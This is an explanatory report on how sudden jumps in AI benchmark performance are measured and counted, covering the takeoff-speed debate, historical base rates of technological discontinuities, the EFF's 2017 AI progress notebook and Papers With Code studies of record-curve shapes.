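# Counting sudden jumps in AI performance from large collections of benchmark results

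## What counts as a sudden jump, and why large collections are used to count them

A benchmark is a fixed test with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The test might be a few thousand photographs to label or a set of mathematics problems, and the score is often the percentage that a system gets right. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes the basic method as splitting the data in two, letting developers do what they like with the training part, and ranking their models on the test part. Because the test stays the same while the systems change, years of results on one benchmark make a rough history of progress on one task. Researchers have gathered large collections of these histories, and some have used them to ask how often progress comes in sudden jumps, though the answer depends a good deal on how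 one defines a jump.

### One invented benchmark

Suppose a benchmark of 100 questions appears in 2015. The best new system gets 36 right that year, 40 in 2016, 39 in 2017 and 48 in 2018. The *record curve*, which papers in the field call the state-of-the-art or SOTA curve, is the best score reported up to each date, so here it runs 36, 40, 40, 48. A *record step* is the gain from one record to the next. Here the steps are 4 points and then 8, so the record rises by 12 points over three years, an average of 4 a year.

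Here are two ways the story could go on, next to the old trend.

| Year | Old trend, continued | Jump in level | Change of pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| 2019 | 52 | 72 | 60 |
| 2020 | 56 | 76 | 72 |
| 2021 | 60 | 80 | 84 |
| 2022 | 64 | 84 | 96 |

With the jump in level, one system gains 24 points in a year, and then the records go back to rising by 4 a year. The curve stays 20 points above the old line. With the change of pace, no system makes a leap that large, but progress triples to 12 points a year and stays there, so by 2022 the record is 32 points above the old line. Counting only large single steps would miss this second development, which is the bigger of the two. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a real change of pace, a recent speed-up on three of four measures of AI capability. The two patterns can also occur together, and a record of 72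 in 2019 could be the start of either, so it takes a few more years of data to tell them apart.

A benchmark with a top score of 96 out of 100 is also *saturated*, meaning that the best systems score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to separate them. The next system may be far better and still gain at most 4 points. According to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months of their introduction. The typical record curve is therefore short and flat at the top, which makes jumps hard to spot.

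### Three yardsticks

One way to size a jump is to ask how long the old trend would have needed to reach the same score:

years ahead of trend = (new score − score expected on the old trend) / old yearly gain

For the 72 in 2019, this gives (72 − 52) / 4, or 5 years. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI is likely to develop, has used the measure on the history of technology. Its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example in which the last record, set five years ago, was 600 units, progress had been running at 2 units a year, and a new development reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at that rate. Because five years have passed since the last record, the new one is 95 years ahead.

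In the invented series, the 8-point step of 2018 is twice the size of the one before, but it counts as zero years ahead once the two years that had passed are subtracted. Dividing by the old rate can mislead when that rate was very slow. If the records had been rising by only half a point a year, the same 20-point surplus would count as 40 years. The old trend also has to be chosen, which the AI Impacts researchers did by judgement. They expected a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data very clearly followed something else, and they accepted a new, faster trend only after two jumps in a row.

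*Relative improvement* does without a trend altogether. It divides a record step by the whole gain the benchmark ever saw:

r = (R_i − R_{i−1}) / (M − A)

R_i is the new record, R_{i−1} the one before it, A the first record and M the last. If the jump series ends at 96, M − A is 60, so the 24-point step scores 0.40 and the 8-point step of 2018 scores 0.13. Since r is a share of a total, it allows comparisons between benchmarks that use percentages, error rates or game points. The formula leaves out dates, so a step that took a month and a step that took six years can have the same r. A step's r also depends on later results. If people had stopped working on the benchmark in 2020, with the record at 76, M − A would be 40 and the same 24-point step would score 0.60. On a benchmark with only two records, the single step always scores 1.

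The third measure is how far a record falls from what a statistical model predicts. A researcher fits the model to past records, often on many benchmarks at once, and uses it to estimate an expected size and a plausible range for each new record. A record far outside that range counts as a jump. Unlike the other two measures, this one accounts for noise, so a 10-point step may be remarkable on a benchmark where records have risen in small, steady steps but ordinary on one where step sizes have always varied widely. However, the count depends on the model's assumptions, because a model that allows for occasional very large steps will flag fewer of them.

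### What hangs on the count

People who study the risks of advanced AI have argued for years about whether it will arrive gradually or abruptly. If it arrives gradually, the world will see weaker, less dangerous versions first and have some time to respond. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a 2008 debate between the economist Robin Hanson, who expected a gradual change like the Industrial Revolution, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky later debated Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend.

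Christiano expects a gradual course, which he defines as world output doubling over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His basic reason is that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will have built a slightly worse one, which will already be transforming the economy. In Christiano and Yudkowsky (2021), he gave two rules of thumb for progress in particular fields. Giant jumps are surprising when many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, and many people will be working on a problem if a lot of money is at stake. He described these as claims about what typically happens.

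In an earlier exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky answers that smooth inputs need not give smooth results. His example is a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out at a neutron multiplication factor of 0.999 and grows at 1.001. He says that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, broke the trend in Go performance even though it contained very little that was new compared with earlier AI technology. He also thinks that the research leading to the most powerful systems could come from an area few people had been working on, where Christiano's rules of thumb would not exclude a leap.

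Yudkowsky and Christiano tried this on a real case and ran into the problem of how to measure a jump. EfficientZero, a program published in 2021, learned Atari video games from only 100,000 frames of play. At first, Yudkowsky thought this looked like a refutation of Christiano. Rohin Shah, another participant, read the paper as claiming roughly 2.8 times the previous best score. Yudkowsky thought this figure was uninformative and asked how many more frames the older program would need to catch up. An outside guess was about four times as many. Christiano replied that, by his own rough guesses, the two previous years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold gain was not very surprising, and that few people had been working on this benchmark anyway.

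Neither man changed his view much, but Christiano pointed out that a striking example has to be weighed against all the times people improved only modestly on the previous record. People don't debate those cases, so finding them requires going through a large number of benchmarks and recording the unremarkable results too.

Even a very good count would leave part of the disagreement unresolved. Yudkowsky pointed out that most benchmarks are not worth much money, so if Christiano's view implies little about EfficientZero, smooth curves on other unprofitable benchmarks can't support it much either. A low frequency of jumps would still make it harder to argue that AI progress is jumpy in general, but it would be weaker evidence about a single threshold that no system has yet crossed.

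### Counts from the history of technology

AI Impacts looked for a base rate of sudden jumps outside AI. It collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped ahead, found historical data for some of them, and calculated how many years ahead of the trend each point was, where the data allowed. It called a lead of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. A researcher then labeled a jump "robust" if the earlier trend seemed clear enough for the new point to be a real departure from it.

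Katja Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reported results for 37 trends (38 in her summary and on the project's main page). Ten events produced large robust jumps, and five more produced moderate robust ones. Another 48 put some trend at least ten years ahead of the best guess, but the background was so unclear that Grace did not find them clearly remarkable. Nuclear weapons are the most extreme of the famous cases. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half the power of TNT by weight to twice its power, and the first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times its power. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) puts that jump at about 7,000 years of progress.

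Other cases are much less secure. The *Great Eastern* was a steamship that seems to have weighed about five times as much as any before it, but how far ahead of its time it was depends on the trend assumed for earlier ships. Its lead is around 400 years if one expects exponential growth, and 11 or 13 years if one expects a hyperbola, a curve that steepens towards the vertical. Warship sizes, the only long series available for comparison, had been following something closer to a hyperbola.

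Jumps and changes in the rate of progress often happened together. Grace saw a relatively sharp change in rate in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest known temperature for superconductivity by 140 years' worth of progress, and the yearly gain went from 0.41 to 5.7 degrees. Grace called the pattern a quick observation that somebody should check before relying on it. If it holds up, a jump is some evidence that more fast progress will follow.

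Two of the trends were about AI, and neither contained a jump of ten years or more. One was the strength of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018. The other was the ImageNet image-labelling contest, where the neural network AlexNet was a few years ahead of a trend only two years long. Little can be concluded from this, because thresholds of ten and a hundred years suit trends in pyramids and bridges, but an AI benchmark's maximum score may rule out jumps that large. In the invented series above, a system that answered every question correctly in 2019 would be only 12 years ahead.

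Of the 38 trends, 12 (32 per cent) had at least one large robust jump. But AI Impacts had looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped, and it warned that its figure was at best a loose upper bound on the frequency in similar trends. There is also some error in the other direction, because the researchers followed some trends for only part of their history and may have missed jumps in the rest.

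Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem by starting from a list that others had compiled for other reasons, Wikipedia's collection of articles on the history of technology. The table that Sempere (2020) published in *Added techprior database* ranges from aviation to candle making. Of 50 technologies, he thought that 19 had plausibly seen a jump, 13 might have and 18 probably had not. He rated 12 of the jumps as "big", which is 24 per cent of the 50 technologies. He mostly read the Wikipedia article and used his judgement, which he knew was a less strict standard than AI Impacts had used. He therefore assumed that only a third of the 12 would pass a more thorough check, which leaves 4 in 50, or 8 per cent.

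That discount is a guess, though some of the 12 do look shaky. His own table lists one of them, the transistor, only as a "maybe". When he posted the list in the discussion of *Conversation on technology forecasting and gradualism*, one reply cited data showing that computing power per dollar had improved at practically the same rate before and after the type of transistor he had singled out. Another reply objected more generally that Sempere's figure is the chance of a big jump *somewhere* in the whole history of a field, and that the chance at any particular moment, such as the arrival of human-level AI, must be much lower unless there is some special reason to expect one then. Each technology he counts also covers more than a single trend. "Radio", for example, includes price, range, sound quality and more, and the jump could come in any of these.

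Estimating how often jumps occur in AI benchmarks requires a large collection of results that nobody assembled with jumps in mind. In the AI Impacts trends, on average 1.4 per cent of new data points were large robust jumps, and those trends probably had more jumps than is typical. At that rate, it would take about 700 record steps to expect ten jumps, while a single benchmark might have half a dozen steps before it saturates. Sources like Papers With Code, a website that gathered results from machine-learning papers into leaderboards, are attractive for this reason.

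Each result needs a date, because a trend can't be calculated without dates, and the scores must come from the same test under the same scoring rule. Missing results can also distort the measured size of a jump. If the 2018 score of 48 were missing from the invented series, the record would go straight from 40 to 72. The relative improvement for 2019 would then rise from 0.40 to 0.53 even though the new system's score was the same, while its lead over the trend would still be 5 years.

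## The Electronic Frontier Foundation's 2017 AI progress project

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) is a non-profit organisation that campaigns and goes to court over digital rights. In June 2017 it launched a pilot project to gather AI results from many fields into one public document. Peter Eckersley and Yomna Nasser built it, with contributions from Yann Bayle, Owain Evans, Gennie Gebhart and Dustin Schwenk. The Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, supported the work.

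In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, Eckersley wrote that machine learning had seen a lot of both real progress and hype, and that EFF wanted to find out the ratio. There was no good single source for the best results on well-specified tasks. EFF was mainly interested in policy and wanted to know which types of AI it should start engaging with on legal, political and technical safety grounds. It was not trying to forecast anything. In *AI metrics*, which is in the project's code repository, Eckersley and Nasser say that they don't know when artificial general intelligence will arrive and that the project is not meant to find out.

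Eckersley and Nasser hoped that their notebook, *Measuring the Progress of AI Research (Archived)* (2017), would grow into a self-sustaining community effort backed by a coalition of organisations. They explained that datasets were missing because the task was large and only "a tiny number" of people were working on it. According to the notice on the notebook, the project was active during 2017 and has not been updated since. The archived tables contain one later result, dated February 2018.

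### How the notebook works

The document is a Jupyter notebook, a web page that mixes text with working code, tables and graphs. Its top-level categories are *problems*, such as vision or translation. A problem can have subproblems, and either can have *metrics*, which are mostly benchmarks. Each metric has *measurements*, each of which is the score of one algorithm at one time. For example, vision has a subproblem called image classification, which has a benchmark called CIFAR-10. One of the benchmark's measurements is 88.79 per cent correct for an algorithm called MCDNN on 16 June 2012.

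Problems also have tags, most of which give the subject. Three instead describe difficulty relative to people, which the EFF calls "a very arbitrary standard". The tag "agi" means that most capable humans can do the task, so an artificial general intelligence could too. "Super" is for tasks that only the very best humans or human organisations can do, and "verysuper" is for tasks beyond both. The difficulty tags do little to distinguish the metrics, since 113 of the 135 in the final version belong to problems tagged "agi" and only one to a problem tagged "super".

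The team entered many of the results by hand and imported others with scrapers, programs that extract tables from web pages or papers. One scraper collected results from "Are We There Yet?", Rodrigo Benenson's computer-vision website, and the team then edited its output. Other data came from the Swedish Computer Chess Association, Gabriel Synnaeve's collection of speech-recognition scores, and earlier work by Katja Grace, whose later count of jumps in the history of technology is described above.

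Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to prioritize results at or near the best performance at the time. That suits a record curve, which uses only the results that set records. The dates are less reliable. If a score appeared unchanged in several versions of a paper, contributors were supposed to use the date of the first version, but Eckersley and Nasser admit that they did not check this carefully for roughly the first hundred measurements. Many other dates are conference dates, so four CIFAR-10 results share the date 3 December 2012. An error of a few months affects relative improvement only if it changes the order of the records, but it does change how many years ahead of trend a result appears to be.

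### Dense and empty fields

The final version of the notebook, which Eckersley and Nasser left in the archive, has 58 problems, 135 metrics and 1,745 measurements, as counted by the notebook's own code. It marks 66 of the metrics as solved. The table gives the number of metrics for some of the subject tags. The rows do not add up to 135 because a problem can have several tags or none.

| Tag | Metrics | Marked as solved |
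|---|---|---|
| Real-time games | 57 | 46 |
| Language | 43 | 11 |
| Vision | 27 | 4 |
| Abstract games | 5 | 2 |
| Science | 5 | 0 |
| Safety | 5 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 1 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 0 |

The 57 real-time games are all for the Atari 2600, a 1970s games console. They make up 42 per cent of the metrics and 70 per cent of the solved ones. They probably account for most of the measurements too. In a slightly earlier version of the notebook, the tables for *Alien* and *Amidar* have 20 results each, and if the other games have about as many, Atari accounts for about 1,100 of the 1,700 or so measurements.

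The Atari results are not independent. The same few papers supply the rows for many games, so one new algorithm could set records on dozens of games on the same day, and a simple count would treat these as dozens of jumps. The tables also mix two ways of starting a game, either after a random number of idle moves or from a position that a human expert had reached. On *Alien*, one paper reports scores of 1,620 with the first kind of start and 634 with the second for the same algorithm. If a record curve ignores this difference, a change in the starting rule could look like progress or hide real progress.

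The number of metrics also overstates the number of separate tests. The earlier version of Eckersley and Nasser's *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* had 134 metrics, 62 of them solved. The four metrics newly solved in the final version are two parts of a children's-book comprehension test and two ways of scoring the same answers on the Stanford Question Answering Dataset. The earlier version also lists the Atari game *Pitfall!* twice, under two spellings.

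Of the project's 58 problems, 34 have no metrics. Eleven problems have the safety tag, but only one of them, detecting pedestrians and other obstacles, has metrics, and all five of those lack data. The code contains a reminder to import the results. Resistance to adversarial examples (inputs that someone has altered to fool a system), safe exploration and avoiding unwanted side effects appear only as headings. The project includes such problems partly to show where researchers might design new benchmarks, but they have no results in which to look for jumps.

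The project's finished tables leave out some results that the scraper found on Benenson's site. The notebook lists these skipped entries, which include more than 30 from the Pascal VOC contests, where a program must find objects in photographs. On one version of the 2007 test, the best listed score doubles from 29.0 in 2012 to 58.5 in 2014, out of a possible 100. Anyone counting jumps from the finished tables would miss this increase. But the skipped list has only three results for that version of the test, and missing entries in between could make the increase look more sudden than it was.

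### The largest step on two image benchmarks

There is no known published count of jumps in the EFF data, and the EFF describes its work as gathering data. But the tables are detailed enough to try calculating relative improvement, which is a step's share of the total gain.

CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs for a program to sort into ten categories, and CIFAR-100 is a similar set with a hundred categories. In Eckersley and Nasser's earlier version, each has nine records, counting only the best result from any one date.

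| CIFAR-10 date | Record (%) | Share of whole gain | CIFAR-100 date | Record (%) | Share of whole gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jul 2011 | 80.0 | – | Jun 2012 | 54.23 | – |
| Jun 2012 | 88.79 | 53% | Jan 2013 | 57.49 | 14% |
| Dec 2012 | 90.5 | 10% | Jun 2013 | 61.43 | 17% |
| Jun 2013 | 90.68 | 1% | Jul 2013 | 63.15 | 7% |
| Apr 2014 | 91.2 | 3% | Apr 2014 | 64.32 | 5% |
| Jul 2014 | 91.78 | 4% | Jul 2014 | 65.43 | 5% |
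| Sep 2014 | 93.72 | 12% | Sep 2014 | 75.7 | 45% |
| Feb 2015 | 95.59 | 11% | Jan 2016 | 75.72 | 0.1% |
| Feb 2015 | 96.53 | 6% | May 2016 | 77.29 | 7% |

On CIFAR-10, the largest step is 8.79 points out of a total gain of 16.53, or 53 per cent. On CIFAR-100, it is 10.27 points out of 23.06, or 45 per cent. The archived version has a tenth CIFAR-10 record, 97.11 per cent in February 2018, which lowers the largest step's share of the CIFAR-10 gain to 51 per cent.

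A single step that accounts for about half of all progress looks like strong evidence of a jump, but short series produce steps like this very easily. Nine records make eight steps, and the eight shares have to add up to 100 per cent. If all the steps were equal, each would be 12.5 per cent, and any unevenness pushes the largest one above that. To see how far, imagine breaking a stick at random points into n pieces. The average length of the longest piece, as a share of the stick, is

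(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n

For eight pieces this comes to 34 per cent, nearly three times the equal share. In 85 per cent of random breaks, the longest piece is at least a quarter of the stick. So a dominant step is normal even when the gain is divided at random. The two CIFAR figures are fairly high by this standard, since only 13 per cent of random breaks give a piece of at least 45 per cent, and only 4 per cent give one of at least 53 per cent. But among a hundred series of this length, about four would still reach 53 per cent by chance.

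Real progress on benchmarks with a maximum score can also be expected to be more uneven than a broken stick, because fewer points remain to be gained as accuracy approaches 100 per cent. The error rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 20 per cent to 3.47 per cent over the eight steps. Even if progress had been regular in the sense that each step removed the same fraction of the remaining errors, about 20 per cent, the first step would have gained 3.9 points, or 24 per cent of the total.

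The other image benchmarks in the notebook follow the same pattern. STL-10, another photograph-sorting test, has six steps, and the largest is 32 per cent of the gain. Three benchmarks have five steps each, and the largest step is 46 per cent of the gain for handwritten digits (MNIST), 65 per cent for house numbers and 72 per cent for one way of scoring MSRC-21, a test of labelling the parts of a picture. The other way of scoring MSRC-21 has only two records, so its one step is 100 per cent of the gain.

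The longest series among these tables is computer chess, with 23 records from 1984 to 2017, and its largest step is only 22 per cent of the total gain. That step came with Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, which raised the record from 2,337 to 2,725 on the Elo scale of playing strength. This was roughly six years ahead of the earlier trend of about 59 points a year. But the notebook's rating for Deep Blue comes from an answer on Quora, while most of its other ratings come from the Swedish association's list. On the Swedish list alone, the record rises by just 81 points in 1997, and the largest step is in 2008, when the rating rises by 303 points and the listed computer changes from a 1,200 MHz processor to a 2.4 GHz one. In both cases, something other than the chess program also changed at the largest step.

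### One algorithm, two very different steps

The September 2014 records on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same date and come from the same algorithm, a spatially-sparse convolutional neural network. Its step is 45 per cent of the whole gain on CIFAR-100 but 12 per cent on CIFAR-10, even though it removed similar fractions of the remaining errors, 30 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 24 per cent on CIFAR-10. The shares of the gain differ mostly because of the rest of each series. CIFAR-100 still had a lot of errors to remove, and CIFAR-10's big step had come two years earlier.

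The CIFAR-100 step looks more modest when measured in years ahead of trend. Between June 2012 and July 2014, the record rose by about 5.5 points a year. The new result came less than three months later and was 10.27 points higher, which put it about 1.6 years ahead of trend. The next record did not come until January 2016 and added only 0.02 points. By May 2016, the record was 1.5 points above where the old rate would have put it, so the lead had almost disappeared. Years ahead of trend cannot be calculated for the 53 per cent step on CIFAR-10, the largest relative improvement in the two series, because only one earlier record exists, which is too few to establish a trend.

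### What later trackers took over

EFF published the data in a machine-readable file under an open licence, which made them easy to reuse. The Stanford-led AI Index, an annual survey of AI trends, first appeared in late 2017, and Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* lists EFF among the index's data providers. The list does not link EFF to any particular chart, so it is hard to tell how much of the index's material came from the notebook.

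The connection with Papers With Code is clearer. *sota extractor*, the website's tool for importing public tables of results, includes a scraper written for the EFF tables and others for sources such as NLP-progress, a hand-made collection of language results. The tool converts everything into one format, in which tasks have subtasks and datasets, and each dataset has a table of scores. This is close to EFF's own arrangement of problems, metrics and measurements, but EFF's scheme attaches a date to each measurement, while the new format includes a paper's publication date only "if available".

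## Papers With Code: sorting 1,079 record curves by shape

Papers With Code started much as the EFF project had, by collecting tables that other people had already compiled. Its *sota extractor* imported the EFF's tables and the leaderboards of single benchmarks, such as SQuAD, which tests question answering about a text, and SNLI, which tests recognizing whether one sentence follows from another. The site's developers planned to extract results from papers automatically but had not yet done so.

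Papers With Code was a much larger operation, covering more than 5,000 benchmarks and 50,000 publications, according to *A curated, ontology-based, large-scale knowledge graph of artificial intelligence tasks and benchmarks* (Blagec, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022). Programs extracted results from preprints, and several thousand contributors added others by hand. Blagec and colleagues also looked at two other trackers and found that Papers With Code already had the relevant data from both.

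*Drawing a map of global AI development* (Barbosa da Silva, 2021) gives an example of a result on the site. In March 2021, a model called EFL reached an accuracy of 93.1 in natural language inference on the SNLI dataset. With enough entries like this, you can draw a record curve.

### Cleaning the data

Contributors used more than 800 names for metrics, in some cases more than 60 for the same metric. This inconsistency can distort a count of jumps. If half of a benchmark's results appear under "accuracy" and the other half under "acc.", one record curve becomes two, each with missing records that can make its steps look larger than they were.

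A research group at the Medical University of Vienna cleaned the data and published them as the Intelligence Task Ontology. An ontology here is a formal catalogue of things and the relations between them. Two members of the group, Kathrin Blagec and Matthias Samwald, spent several months going through the imported tasks and metrics. They arranged the tasks under 16 broad classes and allowed a task to belong to more than one, so answering questions about a picture falls under both vision and language. They also merged the many names for each metric into one, using the title of its Wikipedia article where that made sense.

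The group then had to determine whether higher or lower scores were better on each metric, since better systems have higher accuracy but lower error rates. The direction was clear for 662 metrics. Another 87 appeared in the data with both directions, and the group settled these by hand. If the error rate on a test falls from 20 per cent to 10 and then to 5, a program that treats higher numbers as better will keep the first result as the record and miss both improvements. To avoid this, the group inverted the scores on metrics where lower is better, so that progress always moves a curve upwards.

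The version that Blagec and colleagues describe has 26,495 results on 3,633 datasets, from 7,649 papers published between 2000 and August 2021. That averages about seven results per dataset, and many results do not set a record.

### Which benchmarks had enough records

Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, used a newer copy of the data, exported in July 2022. They studied how researchers create, saturate and abandon benchmarks, but only in computer vision and language processing.

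| | Language | Vision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks with at least one result | 1,318 | 2,447 | 3,765 |
| Benchmarks with results at three or more dates | 661 | 1,274 | 1,935 |
| Tasks with at least one result | 346 | 601 | 947 |
| Tasks with results at three or more dates | 197 | 386 | 583 |

Almost half of the benchmarks have results from only one or two dates, which is too few to show any shape. To compare shapes, Ott and colleagues kept only the record curves with at least five entries spread over at least a year. This left 654 benchmarks, or 17 per cent of the total. Researchers often score a benchmark in several ways, so these 654 benchmarks produced 1,079 curves, not all of them independent.

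The filter excludes the shortest curves, which have so few steps that one can make up most or all of the gain. But it can also remove real jumps. If one system takes a benchmark from a poor score to a nearly perfect one, little room remains for further records, and the benchmark may never reach five.

### Rescaling the curves

The 1,079 curves use many different units, so Ott and colleagues rescaled each to run from 0 to 1:

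rescaled score = (R − A) / (M − A)

R is the record at a given date, A is the first record and M is the last. Every curve therefore starts at 0 and ends at 1. Each step's height on the rescaled curve equals its relative improvement, because both calculations divide by the same total gain.

They also put the curves on a common time scale. They turned each curve into a daily series, carrying the latest record forward until the next one, and then resampled all the series to the same length. A one-year curve therefore ends up as long as an eight-year curve, though a rise over the last tenth would take about five weeks in the one-year curve and almost ten months in the eight-year curve.

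After this treatment, a benchmark on which accuracy rose from 90.0 to 90.5 per cent can look identical to one on which it rose from 20 to 90. The shape still shows when most of the progress came, but not how large it was or how many months it took.

### How a self-organising map sorts them

Ott and colleagues sorted the curves with a self-organising map, a method Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the early 1980s. It groups similar items without anyone labelling them first. The method represents a large set of data by a small set of models arranged on a grid (Kohonen, 2013, *Essentials of the self-organizing map*). Here each item is a rescaled record curve, and each model is also a curve.

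The program gives the models random starting shapes. It then takes one real curve and measures its distance from each model, usually by squaring the differences at every point in time, adding up the squares and taking the square root. It moves the closest model slightly towards the real curve and also adjusts that model's neighbours on the grid, so similar models end up next to each other. It repeats this with another curve. After many rounds the models settle into typical shapes, and each real curve is grouped with its nearest model.

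Ott and colleagues ran 50,000 rounds, or about 46 for each curve. They set the neighbourhood to 0.3 of the distance between models, which is so narrow that the neighbours would hardly have moved. This makes the procedure similar to k-means clustering, a common technique for dividing data into a chosen number of groups. Kohonen treats k-means as a close relative of his own method.

For practical work, Kohonen recommends only a different version, in which the program processes all the items before it adjusts the models. He considers it faster and safer, and it does not need a "learning rate", the setting that controls how far a model moves in each round. Ott and colleagues list a learning rate of 0.1, so they seem to have used the one-at-a-time version. With random starting shapes, some borderline curves might fall into another group on another run.

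The sorting gave three groups.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation followed by a burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues refer to 378 and 241 "benchmarks", but these must be curves, because the three counts add up to 1,079 and the study had only 654 benchmarks.

The paper illustrates the shapes with individual benchmarks. On ImageNet, an image-labelling test, the record rose steadily for years. On UCF101, a test of recognising actions in videos, it rose early and then stalled for a long time. On the PROTEINS benchmark, it hardly moved for some time and then rose sharply.

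A curve can flatten because the technology stopped improving, researchers lost interest in the benchmark, or scores reached the highest level possible. The sorting does not distinguish between these causes. It also does not show whether a curve in the "saturation" group came close to the benchmark's maximum, because a rescaled curve ends at 1 whether the last record was 60 per cent or 99 per cent.

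### How a jump can end up in the wrong group

The invented benchmark from the start of the report shows why it would be a mistake to read the 22 per cent as the share of benchmarks on which AI performance jumped.

Ott and colleagues also drew three ideal curves from formulas and looked for the real curves most like each one. Steady growth is a straight line. Early saturation is f(x) = −1/x with x running from 1 to 50, which makes about half of its total rise in the first 2% of the time. The late burst uses the same formula with x running from −50 to −1, and makes about half of its rise in the last 2%.

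The table compares these ideals with the three ways the invented series could continue to 2022. It uses the rescaled record at the end of each year, and a smaller number means a closer match.

| Invented series, 2015–2022 | Distance from straight line | From early saturation | From late burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old trend, continued | 0.14 | 1.34 | 1.23 |
| Jump in level | 0.35 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| Change of pace | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0.98 |

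The second series jumps 24 points in one year, five years ahead of trend, but the straight line is still by far its closest match. The jump comes in the middle, with slow progress on both sides, so the curve stays fairly close to the diagonal. The change-of-pace series comes nearest to the late burst, though no single step in it stands out nearly as much.

The result also depends on when the data stop. At the end of 2019, just after the jump, the second series would have been closer to a late burst (0.31) than to a straight line (0.59), but it would have had only four records, too few to pass the filter. With one more ordinary record in 2020 it would have passed, but by then it would have been closer to a straight line (0.45) than to a late burst (0.88), so the jump would not have counted as a burst in any year.

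The program's own models are probably gentler than these formulas, since they come from many real curves, so the program might well have put the change of pace in the burst group. That would not make the group a better count of jumps. A late burst is a curve that gains most of its height near the end, either in one leap or in a quick series of moderate steps. A curve that jumps early or halfway through would go in one of the other groups.

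The number of groups also affects the result. In a self-organising map, the size of the grid limits how many models there can be, and every curve is assigned to one of them, even if it resembles none very closely. With a fourth model for curves that leap in the middle, some of the 1,079 would probably have changed groups, and the 22 per cent could have been different with the same data. Ott and colleagues do not compare three groups with four or five in the article.

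They also set no threshold for how sharp a rise must be, and they do not compare the groups with what chance would produce. If a record curve's steps came at random times and in random sizes, with no tendency to speed up or slow down, the same curve rotated 180 degrees would be just as likely. Random curves should therefore level off early about as often as they stay low and rise late, so some late risers would appear by chance. In the real data, curves that levelled off early outnumbered late risers by 378 to 241, as one would expect if many benchmarks were running out of points to gain.

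The 22 per cent is also a share of whole curves, so it is not directly comparable with AI Impacts' finding that 1.4 per cent of new data points were large robust jumps. Each curve has at least five records and so at least four steps, which makes at least 4,316 steps in all. If each of the 241 burst-shaped curves contained exactly one jump and the other curves contained none, jumps would make up at most 5.6 per cent of the steps. Neither assumption is likely to be true, but the calculation shows roughly how much smaller the figure becomes when one counts steps instead of curves.

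### Maps of relative improvement

Ott and colleagues also calculated the relative improvement of each individual record and plotted the results on two maps, one for language and one for vision. Each task has a row, with time running from left to right. A dash marks the first result on a benchmark, and diamonds mark later records, coloured by the size of the gain. The maps keep the real dates, so a reader can see whether large gains on different tasks came at the same time.

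On the language map, records first became frequent in information extraction, sentiment analysis, language modelling and question answering, between 2014 and 2016. The relative improvements were modest until 2018. Ott and colleagues then saw "a slight clustering" of large ones around 2018 and 2019. They suggest that AI's language abilities may have improved quickly then, while benchmark scores still had room to rise.

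This reading is plausible, but the way the maps were drawn could produce some of the same pattern. When several records for one task were set in the same month, the maps show only the largest relative improvement, so a task with many benchmarks has more chances of showing a large one. If one record in ten were a large gain, a month with a single record would show a large gain 10 per cent of the time, and a month with five unrelated records would do so 41 per cent of the time. The number of benchmarks with new records grew especially fast in 2017 and 2018, and researchers introduced many new language benchmarks in 2018 and 2019, so more large diamonds would appear in those years even if the typical gain had stayed the same.

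New benchmarks also tend to have short record curves, which bring large relative improvements. The maps include benchmarks with results from as few as three dates.

In an earlier analysis of 115 language tasks, Barbosa da Silva instead averaged results that shared a date, first across models and then across metrics, and compared the tasks by their patterns of gains. He found one group of tasks that progressed in finer steps than the rest. Averaging makes a task with many benchmarks look smoother, because it combines a large gain with several small ones, while taking the maximum makes the same task look more jumpy. Both choices are valid, but they could produce very different counts of jumps.

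The vision map has no comparable cluster. Steady work on image classification began in 2013, and notable advances followed in 3D vision from 2016, in image generation from 2017 and in learning from very few examples in 2018 and 2019. Ott and colleagues thought the patterns across these tasks were too varied for any simple account to fit.

They also tracked how many benchmarks were still producing records. In 2020 the number stagnated, more markedly in language than in vision. This might suggest that progress had slowed, but Ott (2022) warned in *The waves of progress in AI*, a post on the project's blog, that missing recent data could also explain a drop in that year. The last year or two on the maps are therefore the least reliable for counting jumps.

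### Were the bursts unforeseen?

Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on AI benchmarks is "prone to unforeseen bursts". They reached the same conclusion in an earlier version of the study, which had data on 1,688 benchmarks covering 406 tasks, according to the technology news site The Decoder. The collection then more than doubled without changing the conclusion, so a few odd benchmarks are unlikely to be responsible for it. But adding benchmarks does not solve the problems with how the study measures a burst.

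To show that a burst was *unforeseen*, one would need a forecast that the burst contradicted. The study makes no forecasts. It looks at finished curves and rescales them using the last record, which nobody could have known while the curve was still rising. A forecaster following a benchmark in 2017 might have expected its 2018 record or been surprised by it, and the curve could be the same either way.

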